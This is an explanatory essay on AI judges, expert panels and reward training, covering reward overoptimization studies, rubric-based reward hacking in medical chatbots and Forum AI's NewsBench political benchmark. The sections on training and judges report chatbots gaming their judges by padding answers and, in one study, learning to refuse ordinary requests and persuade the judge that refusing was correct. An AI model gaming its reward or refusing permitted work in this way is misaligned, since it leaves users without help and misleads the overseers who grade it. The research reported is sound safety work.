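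A newer trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The Polish result may therefore reflect a habit that fades once doctors stop using the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

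Judging a chatbot's answers is a different skill from spotting growths on a moving image, so the colonoscopy results may not carry over. The clinic's physicians might also gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary answer looks like, because they would stop seeing most ordinary answers, whereas the Polish doctors still examined every patient. The random audit would give the physicians 300 answers a month to judge unaided, most of them routine. If the clinic repeats a few old answers in each audit, it can also check whether its physicians' standards are changing.

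## What happens when the model's verdicts are used for training

If the clinic's judge does well in its audits, the developers may want to use its scores to train the chatbot. The audits measure the judge's accuracy on answers the chatbot writes without that training. Training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score highly, including any the judge overrates. The judge's accuracy in the audits is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers the chatbot writes after training.

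### From verdicts to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. This process repeats with thousands of questions. One common method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the best answer gets +1.67 and the worst gets −1.

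Only differences within the group matter, so a judge that is equally harsh on every answer does no damage. A slight preference for long answers can do a lot of damage, because if the four answers differ only in length, dividing by the standard deviation turns that preference into a full-sized reward.

The scores can come from a reward model fitted to experts' choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. They can also come from a rubric. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and software adds up the weights:

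reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features avoided) / total weight

Suppose the clinic gives 5 points for mentioning blood thinners, 3 for the fasting time and 2 for not sending the patient to emergency care unnecessarily. An answer that leaves out only the fasting time gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a maths answer against a key is the same method with a single criterion.

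### Why the highest score overstates the gain

The effect of selection is easiest to see without any training. Suppose the chatbot writes several drafts for each question, and the clinic sends the one with the highest score. The drafts' true quality averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5. The judge's score is the true quality plus an error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 5. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022):

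true gain = apparent gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Both variances are 25, so the true gain is half the apparent gain. With 16 drafts, the winner's score averages 82.5, but its true quality averages 76.2. The winner is usually a fairly good answer that the judge also overrated.

With errors like these, choosing from more drafts still helps. Rare large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one draft in 1,000 gives dangerous advice in a form that the judge always scores at 100, although its true quality is 50. An audit of 300 ordinary answers would have a 74% chance of including no such drafts. The last column of the table shows what happens when the clinic selects from drafts that include them.

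| Drafts per question | Winning score, ordinary errors only | True quality, ordinary errors only | True quality with the rare error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 82.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 100 | 87.7 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| 1,000 | 92.9 | 81.5 | 61.6 |

With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the dangerous advice, and such a draft is nearly always the one chosen. The clinic would do better to send the first draft. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because once the chatbot produces such an answer, training makes similar answers more common.

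### The curve Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a chatbot against each small model and checked the results with the large one.

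The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from the original ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The gain peaks when ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when ln d = α/β. According to the formula, the gain is therefore gone when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

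Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that are unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Ordinary random error can't explain the decline, since in the clinic example it only halves the gain.

Larger reward models and more labels both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Today's judges start with much more knowledge than those GPT-3-era models, so 2,000 isn't a minimum for the clinic. But the shape of the curve does extend to newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

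### What rubric training has improved

Training on criteria that experts have checked can raise a model's benchmark scores at a modest cost. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three physicians compare each of 7,034 pairs of answers. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each pair, one physician suggested corrections, and another checked the revision. Training a small model on this material raised its score on HealthBench's hard questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. The work cost about $15,200 and took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours, or just over five minutes per pair, which seems very short for three comparisons and a reviewed rubric. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the higher score doesn't show that physicians would prefer the new answers.

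*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics written entirely by experts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar work. Training on 1,000 prompts raised the share of criteria a small model met on new tasks by 15.5 percentage points, and raised its scores on two outside benchmarks by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the rubrics.

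A blinded comparison by physicians has given stronger evidence of improvement. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model through simulated consultations. An AI judge that was given the correct diagnosis scored each consultation, using criteria that drew heavily on published clinical scales. Physicians then compared the trained and original models on 97 cases. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and the original in 10.3%. They found the trained model much more thorough and saw no significant difference in invented facts.

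The reward in this experiment included large penalties for dangerous treatment and invented information, and a smaller one for very long conversations. Without the length penalty, the model went through exhaustive lists of symptoms. Oncologists who reviewed a separate set of cases noticed that the model trained with the penalty still often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a patient.

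The results were more mixed in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where a model had extracted the rubrics from research papers. Experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of their comparisons, but they chose its plan as the clearer one only 43.7% of the time and as the more feasible one only 36.4% of the time.

### What models learn to exploit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished exploiting a judge that misapplies the rubric from exploiting a rubric that leaves something out. They trained a model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge grading its answers against automatically generated rubrics. Three leading models not used in the training then applied the same rubrics.

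On the chatbot's medical answers before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of criteria and wrongly gave credit on 10%. These mistakes mattered much more once the chatbot was trained on the judge's verdicts. All three models rejected 39% of the credit the chatbot had newly earned from the judge at the first check, and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements. The chatbot's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

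With the strong judge, the share of rejected credit stayed between 15 and 21% on medical questions, but the rubrics still caused problems. The three models preferred the trained chatbot's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, and the original chatbot's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

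About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. A chatbot can earn most of that reward by adding facts and disclaimers. Physicians' rubrics can have the same weakness, since 76% of the weight in HealthBench rewards inclusion. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead someone.

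Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask human experts to rate the trained chatbot's answers, and the three models may share a bias against long ones. The physicians in the Google experiment judged rubric training much more favourably. The penalties in Google's reward may explain part of the difference, but the chatbots, tasks and judges differed too, and neither experiment tested the penalties separately.

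### Why the training judge can't grade the result

If developers use one judge for both training and benchmarking, its mistakes raise the benchmark score just as they raised the reward. In the clinic example with 1,000 drafts and the rare error, the judge would give the chosen answers an average score of about 97, while their true quality would average 62. Liévin and colleagues reused the training judge in one of their tests. They acknowledge that the results mainly show that the model learned to optimise its training signals, and they rely on their other tests instead.

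A second judge trained on the same expert labels is only a partial check. Suppose the first judge's error variance of 25 consists of 15 that comes from the labels, such as a danger the whole panel missed, and 10 that is its own. The second judge has the same 15 and a separate 10. For answers chosen by the first judge, the second judge will report on average:

(25 + 15) / (25 + 25) = 80% of the apparent gain

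The true gain is still 50%. The second judge seems to confirm most of the improvement because it repeats the panel's errors. A judge with completely unrelated errors would measure a 50% gain on average, even if it were less accurate on individual answers. This matters to anyone who buys both training data and evaluation from one company, such as Forum AI.

Related models can cause a similar problem even without shared expert labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes evidence that model judges favour answers from their own model family, and warns that developers often use closely related models to create training data and to evaluate the result.

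*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can agree closely with a gold standard and still fail when its scores are used for training. The study used one large model as the gold standard and fine-tuned smaller judges on its labels. On ordinary answers, one judge's agreement with the gold standard reached an alpha of 0.88. But chatbots trained on that judge's scores learned to get nearly perfect scores from it while their scores from the gold standard fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

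Other judges learned to reproduce the gold standard's reasoning as well as its scores. Chatbots trained against these judges also scored highly with the gold standard, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one chatbot had learned to refuse ordinary requests and persuade the judge that refusing was correct. It also beat the comparison model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, which used a different judge, GPT-4.1, from the same developer as the gold standard. Changing the judge therefore doesn't replace having people read some of the answers.

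### What the remedies cost in expert time

Fresh expert labels on the trained chatbot's answers can be used to identify which answers the judge overrates. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × ln k to the gold gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short. There is more direct evidence that fresh labels help in the earlier finding that judges retrained on newer models' answers rated those models' answers better. At two minutes an answer, labelling 300 answers after each of four rounds would take the clinic's physicians 40 hours. If the same physicians do all the labelling, the new labels will repeat any systematic errors the physicians share.

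A separate panel for evaluation can catch some of those errors, as well as faults that the training judge misses. In the co-scientist project, the training judge's scores for cost and effort efficiency rose while a stronger model's scores fell, and the experts then found the plans less feasible. That study took 225 expert hours, because three experts spent up to 45 minutes on each of 100 pairs of plans. Chatbot answers are quicker to read, so three outside physicians could compare 100 pairs in about 20 hours in total, at two minutes an answer. They should judge overall quality before they see the rubric, or they may overlook whatever it leaves out. *CLR-voyance* (2026) separated training and evaluation less, using one set of clinicians' annotations both to adapt its judge's prompts and to compare the trained model with others.

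Using several judges takes almost no expert time once experts have validated them, but it helps only with errors the judges don't share. In the example above, averaging four judges trained on the same labels would raise the true share of the apparent gain from 50% to 59%, compared with 80% for four independent judges. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) used a small grader for training and GPT-4.1 for its HealthBench results, then rescored the answers with other graders. According to the paper, this makes it less likely that the gains depend on one grader but doesn't fully rule out bias in the reward. Varying the judges' instructions may also help, since the same three models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric.

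Early stopping also takes little extra work. The co-scientist team compared the training judge with a stronger model throughout training, saw their scores diverge at about step 120, and used the version from step 100. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop without an outside judge. They took the answers the chatbot gave with the rubric in its prompt and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In each of the four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' scores, while the weak judge's scores gave no reason to stop.

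Stopping early works only if the signal can detect the fault. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last check, even though the reference models preferred the original chatbot when they judged without a rubric. The clinic could have two physicians compare 50 pairs of answers at each of three points in training, which would take about 20 hours. This is too few to find a rare danger, but enough to notice if most answers have become worse.

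## Whose judgment becomes the standard

Measuring how closely a model follows its experts doesn't show whether the developer chose the right experts. Few people would object to using the physicians' judgment at the clinic, because the physicians are responsible for the patients. The choice is harder to defend when a company turns one panel's views on politics into scores for chatbots that millions of people use. Forum AI has done this with NewsBench, and has published enough about its method to show where it relies on the panel's judgment.

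### The panel behind NewsBench

When Forum AI launched, Axios reported that it had a network of more than 500 experts. They included the Democratic former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, the Republican former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, the historian Niall Ferguson and the CNN anchor Fareed Zakaria. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* also listed Iván Duque Márquez, a former president of Colombia, and the HumanX conference later named Antony Blinken, a former secretary of state, as another of the experts. Forum AI pays some of its experts, others hold equity, and some take part for the publicity.

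Forum AI chooses experts by four principles. They must be able to reason dispassionately about contested issues, even if they have partisan views. They must have public reputations, which should make them harder to pressure. As a group, they should reason better than current AI systems about the hardest political questions. They should come from different professions, because a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic will notice different faults in an account of a disputed military strike.

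*NewsBench*, the methods paper by Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes two tiers of experts. Senior journalists, intelligence professionals and government leaders set the standards in interviews. Specialists, such as a regional expert at a foreign policy institute, then help refine the standards and label the responses. At least two specialists label each test item, and a senior expert decides when they disagree. One person can therefore decide a disputed label, although *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, the company's white paper by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), describes a larger group voting on deep disagreements.

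Forum AI says it has no anonymous raters, but neither paper names the specialists who did the labelling. Reputation is a weak safeguard if outsiders can't tell who made each judgment.

### What the benchmark found

NewsBench tested four chatbots on about 3,100 prompts (3,136 in the announcement, 3,135 in the paper). Just under half came from places where people discuss politics online, and experts or software wrote the rest. AI judges then checked each response for neutrality, false claims and the quality of its sources.

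| Chatbot | Passed neutrality | No false claims | Claims judged false | Claims per response | Source quality (0–100) | Direction of biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.30% | 17.0 | 81.5 | 12.7 times more often left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.07% | 11.5 | 78.8 | 4.9 times more often left |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.85% | 13.9 | 74.3 | 15.5 times more often left |
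| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.62% | 19.0 | 73.7 | 4.2 times more often right |

The last column covers only answers that failed the neutrality check and leaned in a clear direction. In one test, the researchers gave the chatbots one prompt saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and another saying that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with each prompt, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini passed both times.

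Even the factual scores depend on a choice about what to count. A response fails if it contains at least one false claim, so chatbots that make more claims have more chances to fail. Grok failed slightly more often than Claude, but a smaller share of its claims were false.

Forum AI led its announcement with a more alarming figure, a 90% chance that an answer about the US midterm elections had a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a partisan slant or a source controlled by a foreign state. This figure is hard to reconstruct. According to The Straits Times, nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. Even if no answer had more than one kind of flaw, bias and state-controlled sources would have to account for another 54 percentage points. Across all topics, those two flaws add up to about 37 points. Election answers may have been much worse, or the 90% may include other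 source problems, such as commercial sites, which appeared in over 45% of all responses. Neither paper explains how the 90% was calculated.

### What the 86% measures

Forum AI announced that its judges had reached 86% agreement with the expert consensus. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, had spoken of about 90%. The papers give separate results for each kind of verdict but no overall figure. The last column of the table is the paper's weighted recall, which for labels like these equals the share of cases where the judge gave the experts' final label.

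| Verdict | Experts with each other (alpha) | Judge with final label |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 79% |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 97% |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 86% |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 78% |
| Truth of a claim | 0.39 | 74% |

The 86% is probably the neutrality result alone. Agreement on the truth of claims was much lower, and the 74% is less impressive than it sounds because only about 20% of the test claims were unsupported. A judge that accepted every claim would have matched the experts about 80% of the time while catching no errors.

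The papers show that revised guidelines raised the experts' agreement on source types from 0.74 to 0.82, and that specialists who hadn't helped to write them reached 0.83 on new material. But the experts fell short of Forum AI's target, an alpha of at least 0.67, on political lean and far short of it on factual claims, both of which supplied headline findings.

The factual test also seems unrepresentative. The judge rejected roughly a quarter of the test claims that experts had accepted, but in the main evaluation it rejected less than 5% of all claims. Ordinary claims must be much easier to check, so the 74% is a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on them. Still, if the judge wrongly rejected even 1% of true claims, about 16% of flawless 17-claim answers would fail.

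Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. They found that in 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was open to reasonable doubt. Forum AI concludes that about 85% of all the judge's rejections were correct or defensible. The review suggests that the judge is more accurate than its agreement with the experts implied, because some of the experts' labels were themselves wrong or debatable.

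The papers also describe how Forum AI built its judges, which its posts had left open. The company refined the instructions given to general models, and the papers don't mention fine-tuning. The factual judge runs partly on GPT-5.5, the model behind the ChatGPT answers it was grading, and ChatGPT had by far the best factual score. The judge can search the web, which should catch many errors that both copies of the model would otherwise accept. But Wilde and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for each chatbot, so ChatGPT's lead may be partly due to mistakes the judge shares with it.

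Goldfarb and colleagues offer one comparison as evidence that expert guidance matters. Their judge identified bad sources with a kappa of 0.79 against the experts, while two AI coding agents that had designed their own rubrics reached 0.30 and 0.03. However, the experts' definition of a bad source included all commercial content, and nobody had told the agents this definition. The test shows that a model can't guess Forum AI's standard. To find out whether the experts' interviews and labels added anything beyond the written rules, the researchers would have to give the same rules to an uncalibrated model.

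The white paper reports the experts' agreement in detail but describes the panel only by type of job. It gives no count of left-leaning and right-leaning experts and no results by political outlook. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set materially different targets.

### Fact, practice and value

Some of NewsBench's verdicts are about facts. For example, Gemini's answer had health insurance premiums in Arkansas rising by 65 to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. An expert may know where to find the right figure, but that figure would be right whatever the expert thought.

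Other verdicts concern professional practice. Claude and Grok cited an ammunition retailer's blog in answers about liberals' views on gun regulation. Experienced journalists know why polling data would be a better source, and most people would accept their advice.

A third group depends on values. Under Forum AI's rules, a chatbot that refuses to argue for a political position on request has failed to be neutral. Someone who thinks chatbots should never write one-sided political arguments would reject that rule, and evidence about politics or journalism could not prove them wrong.

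In NewsBench, experts agreed far more about neutrality than about the truth of claims. They judged neutrality by following a flowchart in which Forum AI had already settled most of the value questions, but when judging facts they had to decide how strictly to read a claim, such as one about what "most states" openly say about the UN Security Council. Their agreement on neutrality (an alpha of 0.72) shows that experts can apply Forum AI's definition consistently, but they might not have chosen that definition themselves. The company accepts that reasonable people can disagree with its rules, but it keeps the full flowcharts secret, so outsiders can't see exactly what those rules are.

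A single label can involve all three kinds of question. Wilde and colleagues list Al Jazeera as state-controlled, alongside Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but not the BBC or Deutsche Welle. Qatar's funding of Al Jazeera is a fact. Whether the funding compromises its editorial independence is a professional judgment, and how many points an answer should lose for citing it is a question of value. Forum AI reports that 35% of foreign-policy answers cited a state-controlled outlet. It doesn't say how many of those answers cited only Al Jazeera, so readers who disagree with the classification can't adjust the figure.

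NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard chose different criteria and got a very different headline result. They asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them. The results don't contradict each other, because an answer can cite a Chinese state newspaper while explaining that its story is false. Such an answer would score well on NPR's test for debunking the story but lose marks on NewsBench for citing that source.

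### The case for experts and the case against

The case for experts is strongest where knowing the subject changes the verdict. Forum AI argues that a typical crowd worker can't tell whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations gives the best version of each side's argument, or whether a casualty figure comes from an interested party. In Google's advertising project, crowd workers often differed from the experts even about clickbait, which supports the general point. Well-known experts also have a reason to be careful if their names are attached to their verdicts.

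The white paper draws on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. A physician often finds out whether a treatment worked, but an analyst who wrongly calls an answer neutral may never learn of the mistake, because nothing happens afterwards to reveal it. By this standard, Forum AI has a better case for using experts to judge facts and sources than to judge neutrality.

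Professionals can also share values that the public rejects. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which 55% of American journalists said that every side does not always deserve equal coverage, compared with 22% of adults. Journalists may have good reasons for this view, such as experience with sources who lie. But a panel of senior journalists would probably build it into the standard, and a benchmark that reported only the panel's agreement would hide the dispute with the public.

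Forum AI's best-known experts belong to different parties but have similar careers. Most have held high office or worked in national media or at leading universities. A former Democratic official and a former Republican official might both trust institutions that many voters in their own parties distrust, and a reader in another country might disagree with both. The Rwandan clinicians tended to rate fellow clinicians' answers higher, which may reflect a shared professional preference.

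The claim that experts reason better than AI systems also needs regular testing. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, an engineer who builds evaluations, said field experts now sometimes make small errors in their test questions that models catch. The fact-checkers' review of NewsBench's rejected claims provides similar evidence. Both cases mostly concern checkable errors, so they don't refute Forum AI's claim about political judgment, but the company hasn't published a test of that claim either.

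### Dispassionate reasoning or a balanced headcount

Forum AI wants a diverse panel but warns that pursuing a perfectly balanced "nose count" can undermine the more important goal of finding independent people who can understand views they don't hold. The media-ratings company AllSides instead puts equal numbers of people from the left, centre and right on its review panels, which have at least six members. It also surveys ordinary people.

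Whether balance matters depends on how much experts' politics affect their verdicts. In a simple case where everyone is on the left or the right and politics affects both sides equally:

panel's lean = (share on the left − share on the right) × effect of politics on each expert

Suppose 70% of a panel is on the left and 30% is on the right, and that politics raises each left-wing expert's pass rate for left-leaning answers by 2 percentage points and lowers each right-wing expert's by the same amount. The panel's pass rate will be off by (0.7 − 0.3) × 2 = 0.8 points, so Forum AI would be right to care more about finding dispassionate people than about balancing the panel. If politics moves each expert's pass rate by 20 points, the panel will be off by 8 points, and balance becomes important.

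Forum AI could measure this effect by asking experts on both sides to label the same answers, including pairs that make equivalent arguments for the left and the right. It could then publish the difference between their labels. The overall alpha can't replace this comparison, because two specialists who share an outlook may agree closely and both be biased. Until Forum AI publishes such a comparison, its claim is plausible but untested, and a balanced panel is an easy precaution.

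A panel is balanced only on the divisions that someone thought to count, so one split evenly between American parties could still be one-sided about a border dispute in Asia. Forum AI currently measures political lean only on the American left-right scale and plans to add other scales. If a disputed label goes to one senior expert, that person's politics may matter more than the balance of the panel.

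A model that agrees with experts may still agree more with one political camp than with others. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 news outlets with ratings by experts and by people from different political camps. The models agreed closely with the experts. For American outlets, they also agreed more with people on the centre-left than with other camps. This may be because experts and the centre-left apply similar standards, or because people on the centre-left judge these outlets more accurately. Comparing the models' ratings with people's can't distinguish these explanations, but checking the outlets' reporting for errors might.

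### How one panel's view could spread

A panel's judgment matters more if it ends up in systems people use every day. The table shows how far this has happened with NewsBench.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Expert labels shape AI judges | Documented |
| AI judges produce benchmark scores | Documented |
| Developers adopt the scores as targets | Intended by Forum AI, not documented |
| Developers train models to meet the targets | Documented for a different benchmark |
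| Trained models become judges | Inferred |

In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Brown said the findings might encourage developers to prioritize news accuracy as much as mathematics and coding. A public ranking puts some pressure on developers to do so, but Forum AI does not name any that have made a NewsBench score a target.

There is evidence that a political benchmark can influence training. Andrew Hall, an adviser to Forum AI and an author of both papers, built an evaluation of whether AI models resist authoritarian requests. According to the Hoover Institution, where Hall is a senior fellow, Anthropic used it to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. That evaluation was separate from NewsBench, so this is not evidence that NewsBench has influenced training.

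Forum AI can also shape models more directly, because it sells training data as well as evaluation. An AI-written summary of its website, *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation*, lists expert-trained judges for reward modelling and sets of example answers for fine-tuning. When the company finds a gap in several AI systems, its experts write original content to fill it. A developer could therefore buy material from Forum AI, train on it and get a better NewsBench score because the model had moved closer to Forum AI's panel. The venture fund of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is an investor in Forum AI. NewsBench's first results didn't include Perplexity.

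Government purchasing could spread a standard faster than a ranking could. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall describes a December 2025 memorandum that requires AI systems bought by US federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and notes that agencies had no established way to test this. HumanX says Forum AI helps government contractors, among others, meet new requirements on bias and accuracy. If agencies accepted one company's tests as proof of neutrality, vendors could have to meet that company's definition to sell to them, but none of these sources reports that an agency has accepted such tests.

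NewsBench's judges already run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. If either company trained a model on a panel's verdicts and an evaluator then used that model as a judge, it would start out closer to the panel's view. A second benchmark built on the same model might then seem to confirm the first.

### How the choice of raters changes the result

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI discussed whose preferences InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had learned. They identified three groups: the roughly 40 contractors who compared answers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia; the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions; and the customers who supplied many of the prompts. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

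OpenAI also tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular contractors. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels it was trained on and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The small drop is reassuring, but OpenAI had recruited both groups in much the same way, so the test couldn't show how people with very different backgrounds would have chosen.

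Later projects recruited more varied raters. For the DICES dataset (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from large groups of people. One part of the dataset has more than 100 ratings per conversation. Jafari and colleagues cite its finding that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate them. The models' ranking depended on which region the raters came from.

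Changing the mix of raters can reverse a label even when each group's opinions stay the same. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another think an answer is unsafe. If the first group makes up 80% of the raters, 54% of all raters will call the answer unsafe, so the majority label is "unsafe". If the groups are equal in size, the figure is 45% and the label becomes "safe".

The choice of raters matters most when a label leaves them a lot to decide. HealthBench's narrow criteria seem to have left little room for consistent differences between physicians. When criteria are narrow, the choice of who writes them matters more than the choice of raters.

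### Ways to preserve disagreement

The easiest remedy is to publish the disagreement along with the score. This requires at least two labels per case, which NewsBench already collects for its test sets. When Gordon, Zhou and colleagues adjusted a measure of how well software detects toxic comments to account for disagreement between people, in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), the software's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Publishing disagreement reveals a dispute only if the panel includes both sides, so someone still has to choose the panel.

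A model can also predict the spread of labels, for example that 70% of experts would pass an answer and 30% would fail it. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to preserve ambiguous cases instead of giving each a single label. But a chatbot has to send one answer, so someone has to decide whether 30% is enough to block it. The clinic might reasonably block an answer if 30% of its physicians thought it dangerous, but not if 30% found it wordy.

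If nobody makes that decision, the training method makes it. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that ordinary reward modelling combines conflicting preferences in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule ranks each option by how often it would beat another option picked at random. Suppose 55% of experts prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 45% prefer B to C and C to A. A would win a direct vote against B. If the experts compare every pair equally often, though, the average win rates are:

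A: (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55

B: (0.45 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.725

The reward model scores B higher than A because everyone prefers B to C. If the developer removed C from the comparisons, A would score higher. The choice of answers to compare can therefore affect whose preference prevails, even when every expert's label counts equally.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) has the developer choose explicitly whose judgment becomes the standard. It trains a model to predict how each individual labeller would judge a comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as 12 people with a certain mix of backgrounds, and the software draws matching labellers from the dataset, predicts their verdicts and combines them. When potential users designed their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The dataset had more than 17,000 labellers, along with personal details about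 them, and few expert panels could supply anything similar.

Training a separate model for each expert needs fewer people but more of each person's time. At two minutes an answer, the clinic's three physicians would need 40 hours in total to label 400 answers each, compared with about 13 if they divided the answers. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, reduced the computation needed by giving one model a separate output for each labeller. On seven tasks, this model did as well as or better than one trained on majority labels. With separate models, a clinic could see that an answer satisfies two psychiatrists but not a third, because it lacks a disclaimer. The clinic would then have to decide whether that objection should block the answer.

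Companies could instead let users choose among models with different political views. Hall warned that a neutral model can reinforce the status quo, and told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that offering a choice might lower the stakes, because no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. But companies would still decide which views to offer, and the choice would work badly for questions of fact, since how much premiums rose in Arkansas does not depend on a user's politics.

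Local panels can correct a standard that doesn't suit the place where people use it. At the rate paid in the Rwandan study, having six clinicians each rate 300 answers would cost about $16,500. That is affordable for a national health service but expensive if every district needs its own panel. The organisers must also decide what counts as local, because hospital physicians and village health workers in the same country may want different things from the same answer.

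Public input is better suited to questions of value than to questions of fact. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well on language and math tests. But the researchers, rather than the public, chose to ask only Americans and decided how to turn the winning statements into training rules.

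The clinic could use different people for different questions. A pharmacist could check whether a drug is dangerous, and the physicians could decide what a good answer about it should include. Patients could help decide how bluntly the chatbot should describe a rare risk of death. If the physicians want a blunt warning and many patients say it would scare them away from an operation they need, the clinic has to decide how much weight to give each group, because collecting more labels would only measure the disagreement more precisely.
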